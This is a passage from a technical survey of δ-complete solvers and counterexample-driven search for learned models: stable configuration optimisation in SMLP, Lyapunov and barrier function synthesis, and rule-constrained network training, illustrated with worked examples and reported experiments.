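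*δ-Decidability over the Reals* extends the idea to formulas with any sequence of quantifiers over bounded ranges. The proof turns a formula into a single number. Each condition t ≥ 0 becomes the value of t, "and" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum. "For all" becomes a minimum over the variable's range, and "there exists" becomes a maximum. For the stability question about the example network, the number is

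A = max over p of ( min over p′ within r of p of ( f(p′) − T ) ).

A stable configuration exists exactly if A ≥ 0. With a radius of 0.5, the best guaranteed output is 6, so A is 1 for a threshold of 5 and 0 for a threshold of 6.

The algorithm calculates A with an error below δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, A is greater than δ/4 and the formula is true. If the result is smaller, A is below δ, so the formula is false when each of its conditions is tightened by δ. With δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 6, the calculated value lies between −0.025 and 0.025. The algorithm correctly reports that no configuration is stable for a threshold of 6.1, although one is stable for 6. Applying the algorithm to the negated formula makes "true" the approximate answer instead of "false".

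This relaxation makes some undecidable problems decidable, but they remain hard. Gao and colleagues show that, even with exponentials and sines, the relaxed problem is NP-complete for existential formulas and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for exists-forall formulas, assuming a computer can evaluate the expressions in the formula efficiently. With a tolerance, a query about a sigmoid network is therefore in the same complexity class as an exact query about a ReLU network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which studies networks applied repeatedly to their own output, proves that verification with a fixed tolerance stays NP-hard even for ReLU networks four units wide.

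### Two different tolerances

In GearSATδ, δ enlarges the stability region, so only a "no" answer is approximate. In the procedures of Gao and colleagues, a "yes" answer is approximate, and the tolerance also weakens the output requirement from f(p′) ≥ T to f(p′) ≥ T − δ. If the stability region appears as a condition in the formula, it shrinks, because the procedure may ignore perturbations of size between r − δ and r.

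A designer who needs a reliable positive answer can compensate by asking for more than the device requires:

| Procedure and query | Positive answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| GearSATδ with T and r | some configuration is stable for T and r | none is stable for T and r + δ |
| δ-complete procedure with T and r | some configuration guarantees T − δ within r − δ | none is stable for T and r |
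| δ-complete procedure with T + δ and r + δ | some configuration guarantees T within r | none is stable for T + δ and r + δ |

For exists-forall queries, the encoding can also make a positive answer meaningless. The general formula for stable configurations has a universally quantified variable y for the output, with the condition "if y = f(p′), then y ≥ T". This is equivalent to

y > f(p′) or y < f(p′) or y ≥ T.

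Its δ-weakening is

y ≥ f(p′) − δ or y ≤ f(p′) + δ or y ≥ T − δ.

Every number y satisfies one of the conditions involving f(p′), so the weakened formula is true even for a threshold of 1,000. A δ-complete procedure may then return "δ-satisfiable" regardless of what the network computes. The designer can avoid this by removing y and the hidden-unit variables and writing f(p′) ≥ T directly, with the network as one nested expression.

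### Searching with boxes

In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao present a δ-complete search for exists-forall formulas, which they built on the solver dReal. GearSATδ proposes one configuration at a time, whereas this procedure works with boxes that contain many candidates. The procedure repeats the following steps:

1. **Find a counterexample.** The solver looks for values of the universally quantified variables that violate the condition for at least one candidate in the box.
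2. **Prune the box.** With these values fixed, interval arithmetic removes parts of the box in which no candidate can meet the condition.
3. **Split the box.** If pruning makes no more progress, the procedure cuts the box in half and treats each half separately.

If every box becomes empty, the answer is "unsatisfiable". If a box that remains after pruning is small enough, the answer is "δ-satisfiable".

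For the stability question, it helps to quantify over the error e = p′ − p. The condition is then f(p + e) ≥ T for every e from −r to r. With a threshold of 5, a radius of 0.5 and the tightest possible pruning, a run on the example network could begin as follows:

| Counterexample | Requirement | Box after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 to 10 |
| e = −0.5 | f(p − 0.5) ≥ 5 | 2.25 to 8.67 |
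| e = 0.5 | f(p + 0.5) ≥ 5 | 5.33 to 7.67 |
| e = −0.5 | f(p − 0.5) ≥ 5 | 6.33 to 7.67 |

After the first counterexample, the intervals from 2.25 to 2.75 and from 6.33 to 8.67 meet the requirement. A box cannot have a gap, so it must also include the values between them. The second counterexample removes the lower interval. The procedure can then use e = −0.5 again to remove the rest of the gap, which leaves exactly the stable configurations.

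If the formula quantifies over p′ instead, pruning is much weaker. The counterexample p′ = 1.5 excludes only the configurations from 1 to 2. These lie inside the initial box from 0 to 10, so the box does not shrink, and the procedure has to split it before the counterexample becomes useful.

### Controlling the errors

The search for a counterexample is itself a nonlinear problem, so the solver can answer it only with some tolerance δ′ and may return a false counterexample. Kong and colleagues therefore search only for violations of at least ε and choose the three numbers so that

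0 < δ′ < ε < δ.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and δ is 0.1. In their experiments, Kong and colleagues set ε to 0.99δ and δ′ to 0.98δ, which gives 0.099 and 0.098 here. The solver then searches for an output of at most 4.901. Because of its tolerance, it may return a point with an output of up to 4.999, which is still below 5, so the counterexample is genuine.

If δ′ were larger than ε, the solver could return a point with an output above 5. Such a point would not exclude any candidate, so pruning would stop. The procedure would then keep splitting the box until it was small enough and report "δ-satisfiable", even if no configuration in the box satisfied the weakened formula.

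The inequality ε < δ matters when the solver finds no counterexample. In the example, this result proves that the output is above 4.901 for every candidate in the box and every permitted error. The answer "δ-satisfiable" requires only 4.9, so it is correct. If ε were 0.2, the solver would not report an output of 4.85 as a counterexample, and the procedure could return a configuration that misses the threshold by more than δ. δ′ must be positive because a numerical solver cannot decide these queries exactly.

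### Experiments on optimisation and control

Kong and colleagues first tested the procedure on 24 optimisation problems with δ = 0.0001. Minimising a function g is an exists-forall problem because it means finding an x such that g(x) ≤ g(y) for all permitted y. A counterexample to a candidate x is a permitted point y with g(y) < g(x), and it rules out every candidate whose value is above g(y).

The lower g(y) is, the more candidates the counterexample excludes. Kong and colleagues therefore run an ordinary local optimiser from each counterexample to find an even lower point nearby. Their table shows that this made the search faster for 21 of the 24 problems, although their text counts 20 out of 23. The effect varied widely:

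| Problem | Without local optimisation | With local optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Booth | 0.504 s | 0.002 s |
| Ackley, four variables | 8.23 s | 0.19 s |
| Holder Table 2 | 52.9 s | 41.7 s |
| Ripple 1 | 0.0059 s | 0.0065 s |
| Aluffi Pentini | 0.03 s | 0.19 s |

Ripple 1 has 252,004 local minima, so a local optimiser alone would probably stop at the wrong one. The exists-forall search found the global minimum in under 0.01 seconds. With local optimisation, the results were within 0.0001 of the known minimum for 22 of the 24 problems, and off by about 0.0004 for EggHolder and 0.0006 for Simionescu. The problems are small, mostly with two variables, and none contains a trained network.

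The other experiments looked for Lyapunov functions, which can prove that a system returns to its resting state. Kong and colleagues fixed the form c₁x₁x₂ + c₂x₁² + c₃x₂² and searched for coefficients that make the function positive and decreasing over time for all states in a given range. With δ = 0.05, this took 44 seconds for a damped pendulum and 27 seconds for a damped Mathieu system, in which the restoring force varies with sin t. For the Mathieu system, they obtained

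V = 54.6950x₁x₂ + 90.2849x₁² + 50.5376x₂².

The solver's answer is correct for the Mathieu query, which covered only times t from 0.1 to 1, but the result does not hold for all later times. The restoring force is strongest at t = π/2, or about 1.57. At that time, V increases at a rate of about 0.87 in the state x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.76. To prove that the system is stable at all times, the query would have to cover a full period of the sine.

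### Other δ-complete solvers

To handle nonlinear constraints, the ksmt solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear ones. If these values violate a nonlinear constraint, the solver adds a linear constraint that excludes them and some nearby values, then searches again. Brauße, Korovin, Korovina and Müller (2021) proved in *The ksmt Calculus Is a δ-complete Decision Procedure for Non-linear Constraints* that this method is δ-complete for bounded problems.

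GearSATδ can also use solvers of this kind for its quantifier-free calls, and a final "yes" is then still exact. But if the search for counterexamples only looks for violations of at least ε, as in Kong and colleagues' method, the returned configuration guarantees only an output above T − ε. A designer who needs an output above T has to check the configuration again against the original threshold or start with T + ε.

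## Finding the best stable configuration: the algorithm and its measured performance

A designer who wants the best device does not know in advance which threshold T to require. They need to find the highest T that some configuration can meet throughout its stability region, and a configuration that meets it.

### Maximising the lowest output

The guaranteed output of a configuration p is the lowest output anywhere in its stability region:

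g(p) = min { f(p′) : θ(p, p′) }

Stable optimisation means finding a p that maximises g(p). In 2022, Brauße and colleagues called this max-min optimisation under a stability guard. If the model has inputs, the minimum is also taken over every legal input.

The ordinary maximum of the example network is 10, at p = 2. But with a radius of 0.5, g(2) = 0 and g(7) = 6. No other configuration guarantees more than 6, so 6 is the stable maximum.

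The best configuration depends on the radius r. At p = 2 the guaranteed output is 10 − 20r for radii up to 0.5, while at p = 7 it is 6 for radii up to 1. The spike at p = 2 is the better choice if r is below 0.2, and the plateau at p = 7 is better if r is larger. Brauße and colleagues point out that shrinking the region brings the stable maximum as close to the ordinary maximum as desired, but this only helps if the device's errors are that small.

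### Binary search over the threshold

GearOPTδ extends GearSATδ, which decides the stability question for one threshold T, to find the maximum guaranteed output. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on this maximum and runs GearSATδ with T halfway between them. A "yes" raises the lower bound to T, and a "no" lowers the upper bound to T. The search stops when the bounds are less than ε apart and returns the configuration from the last "yes".

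The example network's output lies between 0 and 10, so these numbers can serve as the first bounds. With r = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the search takes eight queries:

| T | Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 5 | 10 |
| 7.5 | no | 5 | 7.5 |
| 6.25 | no | 5 | 6.25 |
| 5.625 | yes | 5.625 | 6.25 |
| 5.938 | yes | 5.938 | 6.25 |
| 6.094 | no | 5.938 | 6.094 |
| 6.016 | no | 5.938 | 6.016 |
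| 5.977 | yes | 5.977 | 6.016 |

The returned configuration may not be exactly optimal. For example, it could be p = 6.497, which guarantees only about 5.98 because its region starts just below the plateau. Raising the threshold from 0 in steps of 0.05 would give the same precision but take about 120 queries.

If the designer has no bounds to start from, the procedure finds them by doubling. With first guesses of 0 and 1, it would try the thresholds 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the example network. The first "no" comes at 8, and the binary search then continues between 4 and 8.

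### An upper bound that is too low

Brauße and colleagues define an ε-solution as a configuration whose guaranteed output is less than ε below the best possible. The search in the table finds one, but other searches may not, because a "no" from GearSATδ rules out only configurations that are stable for the larger radius r + δ.

In the earlier example with a radius of 0.95 and δ = 0.1, GearSATδ may return "no" at any threshold above 5.7, although p = 7 guarantees an output of 6. The binary search can then end with a lower bound of 5.664 and an upper bound of 5.703. The configuration it returns guarantees at least 5.664, but the upper bound is wrong for the requested radius.

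Let V(r) be the best output that any configuration guarantees for radius r. The meaning of the two answers implies that the final lower bound l satisfies

V(r + δ) − ε < l ≤ V(r).

The shortfall can therefore be larger than ε. If the output changes by at most K when every knob moves by at most 1, then V(r + δ) is at most Kδ below V(r), and the total shortfall is less than ε + Kδ. The example network's steepest slope is 20, so its limit is 2.05, although the actual shortfall above was only 0.34. Reducing ε alone does not remove the Kδ term, so the designer also has to reduce δ, especially if the model is steep.

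The theorem in the 2022 paper describes the search as δ-complete, which is consistent with this weaker guarantee. But a reader who sees only the definition of an ε-solution could easily expect a stronger one.

### Bayesian optimisation

Evaluating a small network at one point takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a solver call can take minutes, so it makes sense to look for good candidates by trying points before calling the solver. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose these points. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the points evaluated so far. The model predicts the output at every other point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function uses both to pick the next point, for example the one with the highest expected improvement over the best output so far. The optimiser updates the model after each evaluation and stops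 after a fixed number of rounds.

Engineers mostly use Bayesian optimisation when each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation, such as training a large model to test one choice of settings. It often finds good points within a few rounds, but it does not prove that they are close to the maximum. Suppose an optimiser has evaluated the example network at the ten points 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, ..., 9.5. The output is 0 at both 1.5 and 2.5, so the samples do not reveal the spike at p = 2. The basic method also ignores stability, so if it finds the spike, it will select p = 2 over the plateau for every radius.

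### Combining the two searches

GearOPTδ-BO, the procedure that Brauße and colleagues presented in 2022, keeps the binary search but adds two Bayesian optimisers. The first looks for candidates with a high output, and the second searches the stability region of each candidate found for the lowest output it can find. If either optimiser reaches its limit on the number of attempts, the SMT solver takes over from it.

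Suppose the threshold is 5, the radius 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The first optimiser may return p = 2, where the output is 10. The second searches between 1.5 and 2.5 and may find 1.6, where the output is 2. This is a genuine counterexample, so the procedure adds the usual lemma, which excludes every configuration from 1.0 to 2.2.

Most Bayesian optimisers cannot handle constraints such as these lemmas, so the procedure changes the data that the first optimiser receives. For p = 2, it replaces the true output of 10 with 2, the output at the counterexample 1.6. If the optimiser later suggests p = 1.9, whose region also contains 1.6, the procedure again records 2, although f(1.9) = 8. The recorded values are closer to the guaranteed output than the true values are, and the optimiser gradually starts suggesting points in other parts of the range.

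The first optimiser may suggest p = 7. The second optimiser finds no output below 5 in that region, and the solver then proves that none exists. If the first optimiser had found no candidate, the solver would have searched for one itself.

The guarantees still hold because both a "yes" and a "no" require the same proof from the solver as in GearSATδ. A poor suggestion from either optimiser can slow the search but can't make the answer wrong. A counterexample from an optimiser doesn't need a solver proof, since evaluating the network at that point shows that its output is too low.

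The margin δ in the lemmas must also apply to the optimiser's candidates. The text of the 2022 paper includes this margin, but the pseudocode rejects a candidate only if the candidate's own region contains an earlier counterexample. If the pseudocode is followed literally, the optimiser could keep suggesting candidates less than δ apart, and the proof that the search ends would no longer apply.

The two kinds of search share their results. The solver uses lemmas from counterexamples that an optimiser found, and a new optimiser starts from the points evaluated at earlier thresholds. The pseudocode discards the solver's lemmas whenever the threshold changes, although some would still be valid.

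### The experiment on six networks

Brauße and colleagues tested the solver alone and GearOPTδ-BO on six networks from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab, with a time limit of two days per run. The solver alone always ran out of time. The networks model signal integrity, the quality of the electrical signal that arrives at its destination. The stability radii were relative to the value at the centre, and ε was 0.05. The solver was Z3, and the optimisers came from the library scikit-optimize.

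The experiment compared four versions of the procedure, with and without an optimiser for each of the two searches. The table gives the highest reported lower bound on the guaranteed output, and the running time if the run finished:

| Network | Solver only | Optimiser for counterexamples | Optimiser for candidates | Both optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 (8,353 s) |
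| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 (399 s) | 1.00 (514 s) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 (1,195 s) | 1.00 (1,107 s) |

With both optimisers, the procedure finished three of the six searches, the fastest in under nine minutes. The optimiser for candidates accounts for most of the improvement. With that optimiser alone, the procedure finished two searches and, on every network, reached at least as high a bound as the versions without it.

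The bound of 0.50 reported for five runs is probably the lower end of the initial search range rather than a result of the search. According to the published counts, the solver proved no candidate stable in any of these runs.

The finished runs also appear to have avoided the harder half of the task, which is proving that no configuration can meet a given threshold. Each run contains four proofs of stability, and the counts show no threshold at which the solver ruled out every remaining candidate. A binary search between 0.5 and 1 would produce this pattern if it returned four "yes" answers in a row, since these narrow the range to about 0.03, which is less than ε, and the search can then stop without a "no". If this reading is correct, the running times show how quickly the procedure can find and certify a configuration near the top of the scale, but not how long it takes to prove that a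 higher threshold is impossible.

### Where the time went

On network 0, the solver alone took about 40 seconds to find each candidate and another 40 seconds to find each counterexample. The optimiser cut the time per counterexample to about 0.16 seconds, but the solver still had to find the candidates, and they kept failing. It went through 5,049 candidates, compared with 1,376 without the optimiser, and reached the same bound of 0.80.

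When an optimiser searched for candidates, the completed solver calls took less than half an hour per run, even in the seven runs that reached the time limit. In those seven, the optimiser's completed searches took between 23 and 29 hours. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points. Brauße and colleagues found that this fitting time was negligible while the optimiser had fewer than about 50 candidates.

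The finished and unfinished runs differ more clearly in the number of suggestions they used from the candidate optimiser. The five runs that finished needed between 96 and 525 suggestions, while the seven others had used between 1,098 and 1,247. Brauße and colleagues propose restarting the optimiser with fewer points to reduce computation, but their first experiments suggested that the points to keep must be chosen carefully.

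The completed steps account for all but 18 to 25 hours of each two-day run. In all seven runs, the procedure had already settled every candidate it had found, so it was probably looking for another when time ran out. Either the optimiser was still running, or the solver was still trying to find a candidate or prove that none remained. On networks 0 and 4, both versions with a candidate optimiser stopped at 0.95. The next threshold may have been impossible to reach, in which case the missing step was the proof that it was impossible.

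### Failed candidates

Most candidates with a high output at the centre were unstable. On network 1, the version with both optimisers checked 76 candidates that met the threshold at the centre, refuting 72 and proving four stable. On network 0, it refuted 255 of 257. Brauße and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimisation cannot find stable configurations without the solver.

The counts support a narrower conclusion, that a high output at one point is a poor sign of stability, so basic Bayesian optimisation would often return an unstable configuration. But the optimisers also found most of the counterexamples, more than 42,000 across the twelve runs that used an optimiser to search for them. In 23 cases they completed a search without finding one, and each time the solver confirmed that none existed. The solver found further counterexamples only after the optimisation library had crashed,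 which happened 1,542 times.

On network 3, the version with both optimisers used the solver only to certify four stable configurations, which took 22 seconds in total. Before those proofs, the second optimiser spent 282 seconds looking for counterexamples that did not exist. This helps explain why the version without the second optimiser was faster on this network, taking 399 seconds instead of 514.

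Some Bayesian methods also search directly for a high worst-case output. They can estimate robustness with high confidence but cannot prove it. Brauße and colleagues did not include them in the experiment, so it does not show how often these methods would find the same configurations without the solver.

They also argue that the optimiser proposes better candidates than the solver, because refuting a candidate took 8.8 attempts on average when both optimisers were active and fewer than three when the solver chose the candidates. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the average includes attempts spent on stable candidates, which cannot be refuted, and these attempts weigh more heavily in runs with few counterexamples. On network 3, for example, 365 attempts produced 18 counterexamples, but many went into the four stable candidates.

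### The public data and the limits of the evidence

In 2020, Brauße and colleagues released ten data sets from Intel, five for transmitters and five for receivers. Each row gives a device's settings and measured output. The timing is a whole number, and all other variables except the channel and the byte lie between 0 and 1. Brauße and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper on SMLP that such problems usually have 5 to 20 variables. That is small for an optimisation problem, but large enough that the number of lemmas can become a problem.

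Others can try the method on the public data. SMLP-Systems' *About SMLP*, the guide that accompanies the source code, gives commands for optimising a decision tree and a neural network trained on one of the transmitter data sets. Both use ε = 0.05, and each run usually takes one to three hours. Repeating the 2022 experiment exactly is harder because the paper does not state the sizes of its six networks or which data they were trained on.

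The experiment tests only six networks, all from one company and one kind of hardware. One of the three researchers works at Intel, which funded the project. The table reports one run for each network and version, and Bayesian optimisation involves chance, so small differences such as 1,107 and 1,195 seconds mean little. The experiment compares versions of a single program, all using Z3, and does not include other optimisation software or solvers designed for neural networks. It therefore shows that the optimisers help this procedure, but not that the procedure is the best available.

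### Several objectives

Designers often have several objectives, such as a strong signal and low power consumption. SMLP can optimise each objective separately, which generally produces a different configuration for each. It can also search for Pareto-optimal configurations, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. This search uses the guaranteed value of each objective, so the trade-off holds throughout the stability region.

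Suppose a designer of the example network wants a high output but also a low p, because a higher setting uses more power. With a radius of 0.5, p = 6.5 is the lowest setting that guarantees an output of 6. The guaranteed output falls to 5.4 at p = 6.4 and to 3 at p = 6. All three settings are Pareto-optimal. The setting p = 7 is not Pareto-optimal, because p = 6.5 guarantees the same output with less power. The setting p = 2 is also not Pareto-optimal, because it guarantees only 0, which is no better than p = 0, and uses more power.

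A larger problem, from a test command in SMLP-Systems, requires the first output to stay above 7 and the second above 6, and optimises three objectives at once: the average of the outputs, half the first minus the second, and the second alone.

### SMLP since 2024

In the user manual, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) describe progress reports that give the proven lower and upper bounds during a run, so a designer can stop early and still use the best configuration found so far. They also wrote that they were adding support for specialised neural-network solvers, which could speed up the slowest calls.

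Brauße and colleagues have continued to develop the software since then. Their download page for version 1.1.1 has a build for macOS 26, which Apple released in September 2025, and tutorials on a problem with two objectives and on Intel's signal-integrity data. They also announce an "SMLP Agent" and features for training and fine-tuning language models. Of the papers listed on the page, from 2020, 2022 and 2024, the 2022 paper still gives the most detailed account of how the optimisation performs, in its experiment.

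## Other exists-forall questions about learned models

A stable configuration is a list of knob values. In other exists-forall questions about learned models, the unknown is a function, a network's weights, a disturbance or a set of features. Counterexample-driven search can be used for all of them, but what can be inferred from one counterexample, and how much computation that takes, vary a great deal.

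### Functions that prove a system safe

Consider a system whose state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x), such as a pendulum with a neural network as its controller. A Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity from the experiments of Kong and colleagues, can prove that the system returns to its resting state 0. The question is

∃V ∀x ∈ D, x ≠ 0: V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0

with V(0) = 0. Here D is the range of states under study, ∇V lists the slopes of V in each direction, and ∇V(x)·f(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. No solver can search through all functions, so researchers fix the form of V and search for its coefficients.

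Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*, used the loop from program synthesis in which a learner proposes coefficients and Z3 checks them. They required only that the Lyapunov function V never increases, which proves that a system starting close to rest stays close to it.

One of their test systems, with its parameter set to 0, is a damped spring with position x and velocity y:

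ẋ = y, ẏ = −2x − y

For V = ax² + by², the rate of change is (2a − 4b)xy − 2by². The learner might start with a = b = 1. At x = −2 and y = 1, V then increases at a rate of 2, so this state is a counterexample. The rate at this state is nonpositive only if 6b ≤ 4a, which excludes every a below 1.5b. The next candidate, a = 3 and b = 1, fails at x = 2 and y = 1, and that state excludes every a above 2.5b. The candidate a = 2 and b = 1 passes because the rate is then −2y², which is never positive.

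Each counterexample adds two linear inequalities, one for the value of V and one for its rate of change. They are linear no matter how complicated f is, because the counterexample replaces x and y with numbers. But only a = 2b works in this example, so with bad luck the learner could approach that ratio forever without reaching it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 100 random linear systems for each number of state variables from 3 to 10, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. With three variables, a run took about half a second and three rounds on average. With ten variables, it took 41 seconds and 18 rounds when the optimisation program Gurobi was the learner, and 45 seconds and 27 rounds when Z3 was. These averages leave out the runs that reached the limit, five with Gurobi and seven with Z3.

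Gurobi's speed comes from floating-point arithmetic, which failed on one nonlinear system. In that system, the rate of change of V = ax² + by² contains the term (b − 3a)x³y³, which outweighs the other terms in distant states unless b is exactly 3a. After 99 counterexamples, Gurobi had reached a ≈ 1.0007 and b ≈ 2.9993. The verifier correctly rejected these values, and Gurobi then reported that the inequalities had no solution. Z3, which uses exact fractions, found a = ⅓ and b = 1.

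A fixed polynomial form may not contain any suitable function. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao therefore used a neural network for V. They trained it with a penalty for violations at sampled states, used dReal to search for counterexamples, and added these to the training data. A successful check proves as much as before, except in a small area around 0 that the numerical solver has to leave out. But the penalty replaces the exact inequalities that the learner had to satisfy before, and it only discourages violations. The next candidate may therefore fail at the same state again, and the loop is not guaranteed to end.

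*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) restores the guarantee that the search terminates by returning to a form that is linear in its coefficients. The learner proposes a central point of the set of coefficients that remain. Each counterexample gives a plane that cuts off the candidate and everything on one side of the plane, so the remaining set shrinks. The search ends with a Lyapunov function or with a proof that the set of suitable coefficients contains no ball of a chosen radius. A negative answer is therefore approximate, as it is with GearSATδ. A method of this kind could miss the spring's solution, because the pairs with a = 2b form a line, which contains no ball.

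Their method also works without an equation for f. It samples the system and uses a known limit on how fast f can vary to cover the states between samples. A few thousand samples were enough for systems with two or three variables. In the best case, the method needed less than 0.01% as many samples as an earlier method that spaced them evenly.

### Enumeration in place of SMT

When V is a ReLU network, its graph consists of flat pieces, and listing them can take less computation than giving a solver the whole problem. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that lists the pieces by starting in one and crossing each boundary into the neighbouring piece until it has covered the whole range of states. Many processors do this in parallel.

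V is linear within each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and checking V > 0 only requires evaluating V at the corners. Its gradient is constant within the piece, so only f varies in ∇V·f, the rate of change of V. The verifier calculates an upper bound on this rate and splits the piece if the bound is too loose.

Suppose V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which a network can compute with four ReLU units. It has four pieces, the quadrants of the plane. One of the test systems in the Hyperlyve paper is

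ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

Where both variables are positive, both slopes are 1, so V changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 10 the rate is 80, so the candidate fails. It also fails where x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, but passes in the other two quadrants. If both variables stay between −1 and 1, it passes in all four.

The verifier returns a counterexample for every piece that fails, which gives the learner more to train on. On the three-variable Lorenz system, it returned 221 counterexamples to an early candidate in under 12 seconds.

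Yarbrough and colleagues compared the complete search with three other tools, limiting each run to one hour. FOSSIL and LyZNet use dReal, while Li and colleagues' method uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that calculates bounds layer by layer and splits cases whose bounds are too loose. The table shows average total times in seconds.

| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
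|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above, variables up to ±10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 |
| Epidemic in 4 groups | 4 | 3.1 | timeout | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic in 10 groups | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

The tools used different kinds and sizes of network for V, so the times do not isolate the effect of enumeration. A second experiment isolates it better, because all the verifiers received the same finished functions. For the robot arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, both timed out after an hour. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7.

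Enumeration suits systems with few state variables. The network with the most pieces in the tests had eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, and Hyperlyve listed its roughly 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking V > 0 is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks but takes only polynomial time if the corners are given. The hard part is therefore finding the pieces, whose number can grow exponentially.

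The positive answer also does not guarantee that the system returns to rest from every state checked. Hyperlyve checks that V decreases throughout a box of states, but a system may leave the box, and the check does not cover V outside it. In the two-variable system above, x₁ grows at a rate of 90 at x₁ = x₂ = 10, so the system immediately leaves a box that ends at 10. The check alone guarantees a return to rest only from states where V is below its lowest value on the edge of the box. LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues instead certify a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system does return. Because this task differs from Hyperlyve's, the certified volumes are hard to compare.

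Hyperlyve also leaves out states within 10⁻⁶ of rest. The dReal-based tools leave out larger areas, with a radius of about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet.

### Barriers between safe and unsafe states

A system can be safe without coming to rest. A barrier function B proves that it never enters an unsafe state. For a system that moves from x to f(x) in each time step, the question is

∃B ∀x: B(x) > 0 if x is unsafe, and B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x) if B(x) ≤ 0

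where γ is a constant that is not negative. If B(x) is at most 0, so is B(f(x)), and therefore B stays at or below 0 forever. For example, if the state halves in every step and the unsafe states are those beyond ±1, B(x) = |x| − 1 works with γ = 0.5. The counterexamples are unsafe states with B(x) ≤ 0 and states from which B rises too much.

In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) start from a trained network B that may not be correct everywhere and look for a part of the safe states where it is. They assume that f is also a ReLU network, so B(f(x)) is one larger network. They use bound propagation, which calculates output ranges layer by layer, to find states where the condition on B(f(x)) holds. They then enumerate the linear pieces of B, which must have a single hidden layer, to trace a connected region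 of these states where B ≤ 0.

A system that moves in steps can jump over the region's boundary into another region where B is also negative but the states are unsafe. Vaisi and colleagues therefore also check that B is positive everywhere else within reach in one step. If their method succeeds, a system that starts in the region never leaves it. The method can fail even when a suitable region exists, because the calculated bounds may be too loose. Neither the search for the region nor the additional check uses an SMT solver.

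### Weights that obey a rule

In training, the designer chooses the weights w of a network, and may want a rule to hold for every input:

∃w ∀x ∈ X: P(x) → C(f_w(x))

For example, P could be "the applicant earns less than $5,000 and has no credit history" and C "the network refuses the loan". The designer normally wants weights that satisfy the formula and also keep the prediction error low. Penalising violations in the training data does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule on other inputs.

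The exact question is much harder than verification because the formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown unit outputs. Wurm discusses the related question of whether changing the weights can repair a network that failed certification. He places it on the second level of a hierarchy for formulas with such products. Practical methods avoid most of the difficulty by enforcing the rule only through the output layer.

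*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) trains the earlier layers by gradient descent and uses Z3 for the output layer. In each training step, the program calculates a range for every unit in the last hidden layer and requires the rule to hold for all combinations of values in these ranges, which guarantees that it holds for all real inputs. If the rule mentions an input such as salary, a direct connection carries that input to the last hidden layer.

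The program first tries a few points in the direction that reduces the prediction error. If none satisfies the rule, it gives Z3 a MaxSMT problem, in which the solver must satisfy the rule and as many optional conditions as possible. The optional conditions require predictions close to the training data. The formula includes the universal quantifier, so Z3 handles any counterexamples internally.

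Gradient descent then changes the earlier layers, so the ranges are no longer valid and the guarantee no longer holds. The program therefore evaluates and saves the network before that change.

The separate ranges can rule out good weights. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and the last hidden layer contains h₁ = R(x) and h₂ = R(1 − x). Both range from 0 to 1, but their sum is always 1. The output w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ must not exceed 1. The weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 satisfy this requirement, since they always give an output of 1. But the ranges also allow h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would give an output of 2, so the program rejects these weights.

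In one test, Goyal and colleagues trained networks on data from 41,417 households to predict five kinds of expenses. The rules required total expenses to stay below the household's income and spending on going out to stay below 5% of that income. A network trained with penalties satisfied the rules for 93.5% of the households, but for 97% of them the verifier Marabou found a nearby input that violated the rules. DeepSaDe's network had no violations, but its mean squared error was 38.4, compared with 30.5 for the penalty-trained network, and it took about 28 hours to train rather than four minutes.

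DeepSaDe lost more accuracy in a task where the network had to read four handwritten digits whose sum was greater than 10. It read all four correctly in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary network, which broke the sum rule in 12% of cases. Across all five tasks, DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the other methods.

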